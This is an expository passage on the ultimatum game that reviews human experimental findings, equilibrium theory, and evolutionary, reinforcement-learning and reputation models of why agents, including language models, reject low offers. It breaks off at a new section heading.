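# Rejection of unfair offers by learning agents and language models in ultimatum and bargaining games

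## The ultimatum game and how people play it

The ultimatum game is a two-player bargaining game and one of the most heavily used experiments in economics. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The players cannot haggle, and in the standard version they are anonymous strangers. A responder who cared only about money would accept anything above zero, but people often reject low offers, meaning positive shares well below half. Some artificial agents also reject low offers, including evolved strategies, programs that learn from reward, and language models. Their reasons are less obvious, since they have no use for money and no pride to protect.

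### Rules and equilibria

A proposer and a responder divide a sum of 10 in whole units. The proposer offers the responder a share p of the sum. The responder's acceptance threshold, q, is the smallest share the responder will accept. If p is at least q, the responder gets 10p and the proposer keeps the rest. If p is less than q, both get 0.

Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. If the responder rejects the offer, the responder loses 2 and the proposer loses 8, which is four units for each unit the responder gives up. At an offer of 4 the ratio drops to 1.5, and at an equal split each side loses 5. The smaller the offer, the less the responder loses by rejecting it and the more the proposer loses, though the responder always loses something unless the offer is zero.

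Game theorists solve the game from the last move backwards. A responder who faces an offer of 1 chooses between 1 and 0, and takes the 1. The same holds for 2, 3 and every larger offer. A proposer who foresees this offers 1 and keeps 9. These two strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium: every move in them is a best reply, even at points that play never reaches, such as the responder's answer to an offer of 3 that nobody makes. (An offer of 0 leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a twin equilibrium in which the proposer offers nothing and the responder accepts it.)

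A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose the players are dividing 10 units, the responder's threshold is 0.4, and the proposer offers exactly 4. The proposer keeps 6, but would get 0 by offering 3, which the responder would reject, and 5 by offering 5. The responder would still get 4 with a lower threshold and would get 0 with a higher one. Neither player gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that the same construction supports any division of the sum.

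Game theorists object to these equilibria because they rest on a threat. Rejecting an offer of 3 would cost the responder 3 and gain it nothing. A threshold of 0.4 never earns more than a threshold of 0.1, and it earns less whenever the offer is 1, 2 or 3. But if proposers always offer 4, the threat is never tested and both thresholds earn the same, so the responder's earnings contain no signal that the high one is a mistake. This makes it hard for an agent that learns only from its earnings to reach the subgame-perfect answer.

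The threat of rejection can work even when it is uncertain. *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game* (Zhang, 2013) analyses a simplified version with two possible offers, one high and one low. If the offers are 5 and 2 out of 10, and the responder rejects the 2 with probability r, the proposer earns 5 from the high offer and an average of 8(1 − r) from the low one. The high offer does at least as well once r reaches 3/8, so an equal split can be the proposer's best choice even if the responder rejects low offers less than half the time.

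### What people offer and reject

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) reported the first laboratory test in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, give the results. Of the 21 proposers, 7 offered an equal split, and the mean offer was 37 per cent. Responders rejected few of these offers, though one turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. A week later, when the players were experienced, proposers moved towards the equilibrium prediction. Their mean offer fell to 32 per cent, only two offered an equal split, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

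Thousands of experiments followed. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent on average, and the most common offer is half. Responders almost always accept offers of that size. Acceptance rates fall for smaller offers and quickly approach zero for offers below 20 per cent. According to Zhang, about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent.

At these rates, low offers earn the proposer less than an equal split does. If the sum is 10 and half of responders accept an offer of just under 3, that offer earns the proposer about 3.5 on average, compared with nearly 5 from an equal split. It is therefore impossible to tell from offers alone whether a proposer who offers 4 or 5 is fair-minded or just good at guessing what responders will accept.

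Behaviour also varies widely around these averages. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The mean offer was 40.4 per cent and responders rejected 16.2 per cent of offers, but the rejection rate in individual results ranged from 0 to 40 per cent. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers offered 26 per cent on average and responders rejected fewer than 5 per cent of offers. In two results from Papua New Guinea, proposers offered about 40 per cent, but responders still rejected a third of the offers.

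The meta-analysis gives only patchy support for a cultural explanation. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped the countries into regions, offers did not differ significantly, but rejection rates did. For a given offer, the rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher in Asia than in the eastern United States (a difference only weakly significant), and about 7 points lower in the western United States than in the eastern. National scores for individualism, deference to hierarchy, trust and attitudes to competition predicted neither offers nor rejections. Respect for authority was associated with lower offers, but had no clear link with what responders did. Many countries contributed only one or two small samples, often from a single city, and two earlier comparisons of Japan with the United States had found opposite results. People in different places do disagree about which offers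 are acceptable, but nobody has shown convincingly which differences between them explain this. Anyone who claims that a machine plays "like a human" should therefore specify which group of people they are comparing it with.

Proposers offer only a slightly smaller share when the stakes are larger. Between the smallest and largest sums in the data, measured relative to national income per head, the offered share fell by less than 6 percentage points. Responders reacted more strongly to the stakes. In the same regressions, raising the sum by one per cent of annual income per head was associated with a rejection rate about one percentage point lower.

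The elicitation method, or how the experimenter asks for the responder's decision, had a larger effect than either. In some studies the responder sees an actual offer and accepts or rejects it. In others the responder states a minimum acceptable offer before knowing what the proposer has offered. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher with stated minimums, although the game and its payoffs are the same.

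The evidence suggests that people don't reject low offers out of confusion that practice would remove. In the meta-analysis, experienced proposers offered somewhat less, but experience had no detectable effect on rejections. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which people played 100 rounds with randomly changing partners, so that no one could build a reputation for toughness. Play converged quickly on equal shares. Güth and Kocher also reject the idea that noise explains the human data. If people make mistakes more often when the mistakes lose them less money, they will mistakenly reject low offers more often than high ones. This fits the direction of the pattern, but people reject substantial offers far too often for mistakes to be the explanation.

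Proposers tend to offer close to half partly because the money is a windfall. When experimenters auctioned the two roles, and buyers paid about twice as much to be proposer as to be responder, equal splits nearly vanished and offers settled around a third, which is still a sizeable share.

Researchers disagree about why responders reject low offers. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) list spite, reciprocity, anger, frustration and inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal payoffs, especially of getting the smaller one) among the motives proposed in the literature. In their own model, a responder rejects positive offers only if they are at least somewhat spiteful, and moral concern raises the minimum offer that a somewhat spiteful responder will accept. Most of these accounts predict that people will reject low offers in the ultimatum game,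 so economists use other games to distinguish between them.

### The dictator game

The most useful of these is the dictator game, which removes the responder's power to reject. One player divides the sum and the other receives whatever the first one gives, so the first player has no rejection to fear. If proposers in the ultimatum game were motivated by fairness alone, they should give just as much in the dictator game.

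Proposers give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of both games, compares 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results. Mean offers were 41.5 per cent in the ultimatum game and 25.3 per cent in the dictator game. After a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others, the figures were 42.6 and 30.6. Proposers therefore add between 12 and 16 points to guard against rejection. The rest, which is most of the offer, is hard to explain by pure selfishness. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) separately pooled dictator experiments and found that 64 per cent of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28.3 per cent, as reported in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023).

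The "Yes-No game", an intermediate design, supports this reading. The responder must accept or reject without seeing the offer, and so cannot reject only low offers. Güth and Kocher report that in the first laboratory study of the game, offers were lower than in the ultimatum game and higher than in the dictator game.

The gap between ultimatum offers and dictator gifts needs careful interpretation for two reasons. First, the dictator game removes more than the veto, because the recipient also loses any means of showing displeasure. Güth and Kocher prefer to compare the ultimatum game with a version in which recipients can turn down their own share, the proposer keeps the rest regardless, and the proposer learns of the reaction. Second, the gap varies between countries. For the most economically developed countries in its data, *Social preferences across different populations* estimates ultimatum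 offers of 38.3 per cent and dictator gifts of 20.6 per cent. For the least developed, the estimates are 42.5 and 36.5 per cent, and the difference is not statistically significant. Ultimatum offers are similar in the two groups, but fear of rejection seems to explain much of the offer in the most developed countries and little of it in the least developed.

The comparison is also about proposers only. It shows that they expect low offers to fail, and leaves open why responders reject them.

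### Three kinds of artificial player

Evolutionary dynamics describe a population in which each member has a fixed strategy, here a pair of numbers p and q. Members play each other, and strategies that earn more spread by copying while those that earn less die out. Mutation occasionally replaces a copied strategy with a new one, either close to the old values or anywhere in the range. No member has to reason about the game. In the simplest such model, the replicator dynamics, selection favours low offers and low thresholds, as Zhang notes, so an evolutionary account of rejection needs something more.

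In reinforcement learning, an individual agent adjusts its behaviour based on its own past rewards. A simple learner stores a value V for each action in each situation, such as accepting or rejecting an offer of 2. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took to V + α(r − V), where r is the reward and the learning rate α sets how much the latest reward changes the stored value. It usually picks the action with the higher value but sometimes tries the other. Since accepting earns 2 and rejecting earns 0, such a learner should come to accept. More elaborate learners also count later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each round of delay.

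An instruction-tuned language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions. Researchers describe the game to it in words and take its decision from the reply. Usually no money changes hands. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded experiments with hypothetical money from their averages, so a model's decisions are not fully comparable with those averages. The training text very probably also contains accounts of the game, since Güth and Kocher found that by 2013 a Google Scholar search for "ultimatum bargaining" returned more than 24,000 results.

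When an agent of any of these kinds rejects a low offer, there are four possible explanations. The agent may be building a reputation for toughness, giving up a little now because future proposers will offer more if they expect it to reject low offers. It may be reproducing a human fairness norm, learned from text in which people resent low offers and reject them. The rejection may result from noise or slow learning, because the agent errs at random or has seen too few low offers to learn how much it loses by rejecting them. Or it may be an artefact of prompting, and the agent would have accepted the offer under a different wording, persona or answer format.

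## Rejection as an investment in a reputation for toughness

According to the reputation account, rejecting a low offer is an investment. A responder who rejects 2 out of 10 loses 2. If the next proposer hears of it and offers 5 instead of 2, the responder gains 3, which more than recovers the loss.

The account has three requirements. Later proposers must learn what the responder did in earlier games. They must then offer more to responders who reject low offers, or less to those who accept them. The responder must also value the future, because rejection gives up earnings now in return for better offers later. If any of these conditions fails, a responder who cares only about its own earnings should accept low offers. An experimenter can easily test this on an artificial agent by erasing the record of earlier games, fixing the proposers' offers or ending the game after one round.

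In an evolving population, a strategy that loses a little in early games and gains more in later ones will spread by copying, even if no agent plans ahead.

### When rejection pays

Suppose proposers offer a share l to a responder they expect to accept it. A responder who rejects l for n rounds in a row then receives a larger share m in every later round. Accepting l for ever is worth l + γl + γ²l + …, which adds up to l/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. Rejecting for n rounds earns nothing in those rounds and m in each round after them, which is worth γ^n·m/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so rejection pays when

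γ^n ≥ l/m.

If the low offer is 0.3 and the later offer is 0.5, the ratio l/m is 0.6. If one rejection is enough to get the higher offer, the responder should reject whenever γ is at least 0.6. If it takes three rejections, γ must be at least about 0.84. γ can also represent the probability of another round, in which case the game lasts 2.5 rounds on average when γ is 0.6 and a little over six when γ is 0.84.

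With a low offer of 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.2, and a γ of 0.2 is enough to make a single rejection worthwhile. Rejecting a very low offer gives up the least and leaves the most room for later offers to improve, so an agent investing in its reputation should reject these offers first. People show the same pattern, but so would an agent prone to mistakes that lose it little, so the pattern is weak evidence that people reject offers to build a reputation.

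The calculation assumes that every later proposer knows about the rejections. Suppose instead that each proposer finds out with probability w, offers m if it knows and l if it does not, and that the responder rejects every offer of l. The responder then earns an average of w·m per round after the first, and the condition becomes γw ≥ l/m. With l = 0.3, m = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, at least two in three proposers must know the responder's record. With l = 0.1, fewer than one in four is enough. The same arithmetic applies to any agent that weighs later rewards, including Q-learners, a type of reinforcement learner. Experimenters can create these conditions for language models by having them bargain over many rounds.

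*Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game* (van Schoor, 2025) recounts how game theorists reached this idea through repeated games. Suppose the same responder plays forever, and proposers offer half until the responder accepts less, then offer less from then on. If the responder is patient, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the threat to reject is credible. It fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Rejecting has no future value in that round, so the proposer offers little whatever happened before. That removes the value of rejecting in the previous round, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson, and Milgrom and Roberts, showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the responder can make deterrence possible again. If proposers think there is a small chance that the responder is of a type that always rejects low offers, an ordinary responder can gain by imitating that type.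 Van Schoor stresses as a drawback that deterrence in these models usually works from the first round, so nobody makes a low offer and nobody sees a rejection. There are also many other equilibria, including one with low offers and no rejections in every round, and the theory does not explain how players would reach one rather than another.

### A game with two possible offers

Evolutionary models address the question of how players get there. The best-known is by Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. They begin with a stripped-down game in which a proposer can make only a high offer h or a low offer l, both below half, and they compare three strategies. G1 offers l and accepts anything. G2 offers h but would accept l. G3 offers h and rejects l. (A fourth strategy offers l and rejects l. It does worse than G1 and dies out.)

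The table gives the payoffs for h = 0.4 and l = 0.1 when two players meet and each proposes once. In cells with two numbers, the first is for proposers with no information about responders and the second is for proposers with some information, as described below.

| | against G1 | against G2 | against G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (offers low, accepts low) | 1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.3 |
| G2 (offers high, accepts low) | 0.7 / 0.8 | 1 | 1 / 0.9 |
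| G3 (offers high, rejects low) | 0.6 / 0.7 | 1 / 1.1 | 1 |

Without information, G1 always beats G2, because it benefits from G2's high offers and makes low ones in return. G1 players lose heavily when G3 players reject their offers, so in a population containing only these two strategies, G1 takes over only if it starts above 60 per cent. But G3 can lose ground to G2. As long as everyone offers 0.4, G2 and G3 earn the same, because there are no low offers for G3 to reject, and their shares of the population drift at random. Occasionally a mutation introduces a G1 player. The G3 players who meet it lose 0.1 each by rejecting its offer, while G2 players accept, so G3's share slowly falls. Once fewer than a third of responders reject low offers, a low offer earns its proposer more than 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 on average, which is what a high offer earns. G1 then takes over the population.

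Nowak and colleagues then let generous proposers (G2 and G3) sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, in which case they offer that responder less. This lowers their average offer to soft responders by an amount a. In the example, a = 0.1 could mean that they find out one time in three and then offer 0.1 instead of 0.4. The second numbers in the table include this reduction.

In a mixture of G2 and G3, G3 now earns 0.1 more than G2 whatever the proportions, so the population no longer drifts from G3 to G2. Between G1 and G3, G1 now wins only if its starting share is above 1 − h + a, which is 70 per cent here, up from 60 per cent without information. That increase is modest, and G3 already won from the larger range of starting points. The long-run outcome changes because the route from G3 through G2 to G1 has closed. There are now two stable outcomes, and if random disturbances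 occasionally move the population between them, it will spend most of its time at G3, the tough and generous one.

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, analyse all four strategies together and find that even an arbitrarily small chance of knowing the responder's type makes the high-offer outcome stable. Without this information, G2 and G3 earn the same when all offers are high, so even a tiny advantage breaks the tie. But this result is for an infinitely large population, and in a small one chance could easily outweigh a tiny advantage.

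Sigmund and colleagues also treat a high offer as a gift worth h − l and a rejection as a fine, in which the responder gives up l to make the proposer lose 1 − l. They compare this with a game in which players reward gifts instead of punishing their absence. Reputation makes a difference in that game too, but the population keeps shifting between strategies. They conclude that a reputation for punishing supports generous behaviour much more reliably than a reputation for rewarding.

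### The full game

A game with only two offers and three strategies leaves out most of the ultimatum game, so Nowak and colleagues also simulated a version in which a strategy is any pair of p, the share a player offers, and q, the smallest share the player accepts. In each generation, 100 players each played an average of 50 rounds as proposer and 50 as responder. Players then left offspring in proportion to their total earnings, and the offspring inherited their parent's p and q with random changes of at most 0.005.

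No two players needed to meet more than once. Whenever a responder accepted an offer, a fraction w of the players heard about it. A proposer then offered the smaller of its own p and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, proposers instead lowered their usual offer by a random amount of up to 0.1, to look for responders who would take less.

With w at zero, both p and q fell close to zero. They stayed slightly above it because mutation keeps some variety in the population, and the best reply to a varied population is a little above zero. As w rose, both climbed towards one half, with thresholds slightly below offers. More rounds per generation had the same effect, as expected from the break-even condition, because a longer future makes a good record more valuable.

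Players in this simulation learn about acceptances but not rejections. A tough responder benefits because proposers have no evidence that it accepts low offers. A soft responder suffers because later proposers can learn of a single low offer it accepted for the rest of the generation. Rejecting an offer avoids creating this evidence, which makes it a somewhat different investment from the one in the break-even calculation, where rejections themselves raise later offers.

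### Toughness is not fairness

The result that Nowak and colleagues describe as the evolution of fairness depends on a limit they place on strategies. They allow only strategies in which p + q is at most 1, so a player may not demand more as a responder than it would keep as a proposer. For example, a player who demands at least 0.7 as a responder may offer no more than 0.3. They justify this limit by saying that players have no reason to regard the proposer's role as the worse of the two.

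They acknowledge that without the limit, if proposers know each responder's threshold perfectly, the responder in effect makes the offer, and evolution leads to strategies in which proposers hand over almost the whole sum. With the limit, a population whose offers and thresholds rise together must stop at one half, where p + q reaches 1. The simulated populations also ended up near one half.

The game with two offers has a similar restriction. Nowak and colleagues assume that h is below half, although nothing in the payoffs requires this. With full information, generous proposers give soft responders only l, so a equals h − l and the share G1 needs to win, 1 − h + a, becomes 1 − l. If l is 0.1, G1 has to start above 90 per cent whether tough responders insist on 0.4 or 0.8.

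The break-even condition also contains no term for fairness. Rejecting 0.1 is worthwhile at a lower γ if the reward is 0.9 than if it is 0.5. Reputation therefore favors toughness, and an equal split requires something else that stops demands at half. Van Schoor describes a model by Poulsen (2007) with a similar implication. In that model, proposers can pay to learn a responder's threshold, and they do so if the price is low enough. Responders then demand more, and proposers as a group end up worse off because they are well informed.

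A later simulation suggests that the limit on strategies may not be the only thing that can keep offers and thresholds from rising above half. *Public Good Games with Incentives* (De Silva and Sigmund, 2010) describes 1,000 simulated players with random starting strategies who each play 50 games per generation. When the players are anonymous, average offers and thresholds fall slowly towards zero. When proposers know what responders have accepted in the past, both averages rise slowly and settle slightly below half. The simulation apparently had no limit on p + q, since the paper mentions none and the averages start near one half, whereas random strategies that obeyed the limit would average about a third. Perhaps past acceptances reveal too little about responders' thresholds for responders to push offers beyond half, but the description is too brief to be sure.

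### Where the information comes from

In the game with two offers, Nowak and colleagues assume that proposers have some information about responders. Van Schoor objects that this cannot hold at the outcome they want to explain. If every proposer offers h, no responder ever has the chance to accept l, so proposers cannot learn who would accept it. Soft responders then look the same as tough ones and earn the same, and their numbers can drift upwards until low offers become profitable again.

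One answer is that people make mistakes. De Silva and Sigmund suppose that a proposer who means to make the high offer h makes the low offer l instead with a small probability ε, and that anyone who knows a responder has accepted a low offer gives that responder low offers from then on. How rare the mistakes are has little effect on whether toughness is worthwhile, because tough responders lose money, and soft ones reveal themselves, only when a mistaken low offer turns up. If γ is the probability of a further round, tough responders do better than soft ones when l < γ(1−ε)h. Apart from the small correction for errors, this is the break-even condition for a single rejection. With De Silva and Sigmund's example offers of 45 and 15 per cent, and mistakes in one round out of twenty, toughness is worthwhile if the game continues with a probability above about 0.35.

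Van Schoor explicitly models how proposers learn about responders' past behavior. The players divide 4 units, and proposers offer either 2 or 1. Each proposer samples z past games of the responder it faces and notices each event in the sample with probability α. A small mutation rate ensures that some proposers always make low offers. The simulations are deterministic, following the averages of an infinitely large population without chance fluctuations.

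When proposers sample one game and have a 0.4 probability of noticing what happened, only the low-offer outcome is stable. When they sample four games and have a 0.2 probability of noticing each, both outcomes are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. In the high-offer outcome, a proposer who meets a soft responder has only a 1.3 per cent chance of knowing it. Soft responders make up 44 per cent of the population there and earn 1.9832 on average, compared with 1.9856 for tough ones. Responders reject less than half a per cent of offers.

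These figures confirm that the reputation mechanism can work with very little information, but they also show that the incentive to be tough is slight. Tough responders gain only 0.0024 on earnings of about 2. This advantage holds in a simulation without chance fluctuations, but such fluctuations might well erase it in a population of a few hundred agents. With slightly poorer information (a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.2), tough responders even earn a little less than soft ones, and only mutation keeps enough of them in the population to make high offers worthwhile.

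When a reputation for toughness works well, proposers seldom make low offers, so observers see almost no rejections. To find out whether artificial agents in such a population are tough, an experimenter has to make low offers to them.

It is much harder to reach the high-offer outcome from a population in which everyone makes low offers. In one of van Schoor's simulations, proposers sample four games and notice each event with a probability of 0.6, which gives them a 97 per cent chance of recognising a soft responder. A population that starts with low offers still stays there. Knowing that a responder is soft gives nobody a reason to offer more, and a lone tough responder only loses money by rejecting the minimum that proposers offer everyone. The low-offer outcome disappears only when information is better still.

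Van Schoor calls a record of accepting low offers a negative reputation, since responders would rather hide it. A positive reputation is a record of rejecting them, and it can help tough responders even when nearly all proposers make low offers, which a negative reputation cannot do. Suppose nearly all proposers offer l, but raise their offer to h when they know that the responder has rejected l before. If they know this with probability ν, a tough responder earns νh on average and a soft one earns l. The tough responder therefore earns more when ν exceeds l/h, which is 1/4 if l is 0.1 and h is 0.4. Sigmund and colleagues include this possibility in their equations but concentrate on small values of ν, where it does not change the outcome.

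Positive reputations persuade proposers to offer more, which leaves tough responders with fewer low offers to reject and so fewer chances to prove their toughness. Van Schoor finds that the two kinds of reputation complement each other, and that models with both can explain how roughly equal divisions arise in societies that did not have them before. Models with only negative reputations explain how toughness lasts once most proposers are generous, but they cannot easily explain how equal divisions arise in the first place.

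### Whether people invest in toughness

Fehr and Fischbacher tested this directly on people in *The nature of human altruism* (2003). Participants played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each with a different partner. In one condition proposers saw the responder's decisions in earlier games, and in the other they did not. Before each game, responders stated the smallest amount they would accept. Everyone then switched to the other condition. Some groups began with the visible record and others without it.

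Responders who started without a visible record had an average acceptance threshold of about 3. The average rose to more than 4 as soon as proposers could see their records. In groups that started with visible records, thresholds fell as soon as the records were hidden. Of the 94 responders, 82 per cent had a higher threshold when their record was visible, and most of the others kept theirs about the same. Higher thresholds forced proposers to offer more.

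This is good evidence that people understand the investment and make it. The change was immediate and went in both directions, so slow learning cannot explain it. Stated minimums cannot explain it either, since Fehr and Fischbacher used them in both conditions. The investment also looks sensible over ten games, since a responder who rejects an offer of 3 and is offered 4 from then on makes up the loss after three more games.

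The experiment also shows that reputation explains only part of responders' thresholds. Making their record visible raised the average threshold by a little over 1 unit, but the other 3 units were present without it. Responders with a visible record also demanded much less than one would expect from the models without a limit on p + q, although they had only ten games in which to raise their demands.

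Fehr and Fischbacher take the threshold of 3 as a sign that people are willing to punish unfair proposers at their own expense. They argue that because participants respond so promptly to a visible record, confusion about when reputation matters cannot explain why they reject low offers in the other condition. De Silva and Sigmund are less sure that reputation plays no part there. They point to experiments in which a picture of an eye changed how people behaved, and suggest that people may still suspect they are being watched even after careful assurances of anonymity. They add that anger would fit this account because it draws attention, and rejecting an unfair offer recovers the money it forfeits only if other people hear about it.

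The two positions are closer than they look, because a person can know that nobody is watching and still have habits, inherited or learned, that formed when somebody usually was. The experiment shows that people distinguish the two conditions, but it can't show where the remaining willingness to reject came from. This question is easier to answer for a simulated agent, because the experimenter knows the agent's whole history and can check whether it ever gained from a reputation for toughness. A language model that answers a single anonymous question has no reputation to protect, so if it rejects a low offer, any investment in a reputation could only have been made by the people whose writing it learned from.

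## Rejection that survives without reputation: noise, weak selection and slow learning

In several models of anonymous games, responders that learn from their earnings never come to accept every positive offer, or take longer to do so than an experiment would last, even though accepting a positive offer earns more than rejecting it. Proposers lose more from rejected low offers than responders do, so they tend to stop making low offers before responders learn to accept them. Responders with a high acceptance threshold then have almost no experience that could lower it. Rejection in an anonymous population therefore doesn't prove that rejecting serves a purpose.

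### Why learning can leave high thresholds alone

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, show the mechanism in a game with two offers. A high offer gives each player 2, and responders always accept it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let x be the share of proposers who make the high offer, and y the share of responders who would accept the low one. Under the replicator dynamics these shares change at the following rates:

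x changes at x(1 − x)(2 − 3y)

y changes at y(1 − y)(1 − x)

The term 2 − 3y is the difference between the 2 that a high offer earns and the 3y that a low offer earns on average, so high offers spread as long as fewer than two thirds of responders accept low ones. The second rate is never negative, because accepting 1 always earns more than rejecting it. But it contains the factor 1 − x, the share of low offers, so the pressure on responders to accept is 500 times weaker when one offer in a thousand is low than when half are.

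If low offers disappear, so does the pressure to accept them, and the population can settle at any point where y is below two thirds. Gale and colleagues don't regard this as enough to challenge the subgame-perfect prediction, because a few low offers might slowly raise y until low offers are profitable again. So they add noise to both populations. A small share of players misread the game while learning and adopt a strategy suited to some other game, which here means choosing each option with equal probability.

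Noise among proposers produces occasional low offers, which push y up. Noise among responders adds newcomers, half of whom reject low offers, and this pulls y back towards one half. This second effect is a form of evolutionary drift, a change in a population's make-up that is not caused by differences in earnings. Drift is normally too weak to matter, but here the pressure opposing it has almost disappeared.

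The outcome depends on the ratio of the two noise levels. If responders are more than about 5.8 (3 + 2√2) times as noisy as proposers, a stable outcome with high offers exists alongside the one with low offers. With a ratio of ten, about 47 per cent of responders at the high-offer outcome would reject a low offer, so a low offer earns its proposer about 1.6 on average, compared with 2 for a high one. The absolute amount of noise hardly matters, and the result holds even when both levels are tiny.

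The result depends on what confused responders do. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5 instead of 3, a population split evenly between accepting and rejecting would make low offers worth 2.5, and drift towards an even split could no longer protect high offers. Gale and colleagues note that they could restore the result by assuming that most confused responders reject. This dependence is a weakness, because nobody directly observes what strategy a confused player falls back on.

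### Noise levels and offers in the full game

In their version of the full game, players divide 40 units, and every whole-number offer and threshold from 1 to 40 is equally common at the start. The table shows the most common offer once the population has settled.

| Proposer noise | Responder noise 10% | Responder noise 1% | Responder noise 0.1% | Responder noise 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
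| 1% | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Proposers offer the minimum of 1 only when they are at least a hundred times as noisy as responders. They offer 7 when both are equally noisy, and 9, a little over a fifth of the sum, when responders are noisier.

A few demanding responders are enough to hold the offer at 9. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, while one who offers 8 keeps 32 if the responder accepts, so the lower offer earns less on average once more than one responder in 32 insists on 9. An offer of 1 would leave the proposer 39 if accepted, but it earns less on average than an offer of 9 once slightly more than a fifth of responders have thresholds above 1. The other responders can have any threshold up to 9. Since nearly all proposers offer 9, responders earn almost the same with any of these thresholds and rarely reject an offer.

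Gale and colleagues also explain why responders should be noisier than proposers. They assume that players are less attentive when they have less at stake, and set each population's noise at b/(1 + s/k). The stake s is the gap between a player's best and worst expected payoffs, b is the noise level when nothing is at stake, and k sets how quickly noise falls as the stakes rise. When proposers offer 9, a responder has about 9 at stake and a proposer about 31. With b at 0.1 and k at 1, noise settles at 1 per cent for responders and 0.31 per cent for proposers. Gale and colleagues tried 16 combinations of b and k, and 9 was the most common offer in all of them.

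They warn against attaching importance to that number, because it depends on how they specify the noise. If confused responders lean towards thresholds near zero, offers fall. But offers barely changed even when up to 95 per cent of confused players fell back on an equal split, because a threshold of 20 earns so little against offers of 9 that learning removes it as fast as confusion adds it.

The starting point matters much more. In each of 1,600 further runs, all proposers began with the same offer and all responders with the same threshold. When both began at 10 or above, the final offer was 10 in almost every run. When responders began with a threshold of 3, the final offer was 3, and when they began at 1, it was 1. So drift can preserve high thresholds, but it does not create them when responders start out accepting any offer.

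Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring high acceptance thresholds to the laboratory from everyday bargaining, where reputation matters, and that drift can then preserve these thresholds. A simulated agent that has only played anonymously has not formed this habit.

From the even start, every population first moved to an offer of 7 or 9, whatever its noise levels. Most got there after each player had reconsidered its strategy about 12 to 15 times. Some populations fell to the minimum much later, so an experimenter who stops training early will see similar offers in a population that has settled and in one that is still on its way down.

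Van Schoor accepts that the mechanism works in the equations and shows that the two-offer game is a good guide to the full game. He also notes that in human experiments proposers learn much faster than responders, as the mechanism requires. But he doubts that it can explain how norms evolve in the long run. In his model, where players imitate more successful peers, the high-offer outcome requires an unreasonably large gap between how fast individual proposers and responders learn. The outcome also does not survive random shocks in finite populations. His criticism matters less for a reinforcement learner in the middle of training, because its rejection threshold does not have to last forever.

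### Learners that add up their rewards

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, study individual learners rather than populations. The basic Roth-Erev rule stores a number for each action, called its propensity. If action k earns a reward r, its propensity Q_k becomes Q_k + r, and the other propensities stay the same. The learner then chooses action k with probability Q_k divided by the sum of all the propensities. It never works out which action is best, and its propensities keep every past reward in full, whereas a learner that moves a stored value towards each new reward gradually overwrites the old ones.

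Under this rule, a reward of zero adds nothing to a propensity, so a responder learns nothing from rejecting an offer. It becomes more likely to accept only after it has accepted, and it learns slowly when offers are small. Suppose a responder's propensities to accept and to reject an offer of 1 both start at 10. Accepting once raises the first to 11, and the probability of accepting rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent. If a proposer starts with the same propensities for two offers and earns 5 from an equal split, its probability of proposing that split rises from 50 to 60 per cent in one round.

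Learning also slows over time, because each reward is added to a larger total. If a responder is equally likely to accept or reject an offer of 1 and its propensities add up to 200, accepting that offer raises its probability of doing so again by only a quarter of a percentage point. Proposers can therefore switch to higher offers, which responders readily accept, before responders have learned to accept low ones. After that, responders rarely receive low offers to learn from. According to Gale and colleagues, Roth and Erev's simulated players spend long periods near equilibria in which proposers offer more than the minimum.

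Roth and Erev compare their learning models with experiments on three games whose subgame-perfect equilibria are similar. With experience, people approach the equilibrium in two of the games but not in the ultimatum game. The models track behaviour well in all three games over the intermediate term, but their predictions differ over the very long term. The comparison supports slow learning as an explanation, because a preference for fairness strong enough to explain the ultimatum game would have to affect behaviour less in the other two.

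The "best shot" game shows why the same kind of learning can have different results. Two players contribute in turn to a shared project and gain nothing extra if both contribute a lot. If the first contributes little, the second must either pay for the project or go without. In Gale and colleagues' simplified version, a first player who contributes a lot earns 0.4, while one who contributes little earns 3.7 if the second pays and nothing otherwise. Contributing little is therefore better unless the second player pays less than about 11 per cent of the time. Confused second players who choose at random pay half the time, so drift can't sustain the threat not to pay as it sustains the threat to reject low offers in the ultimatum game. In experiments, people also play close to the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the first player contributes little and the second pays.

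### When success is hard to see

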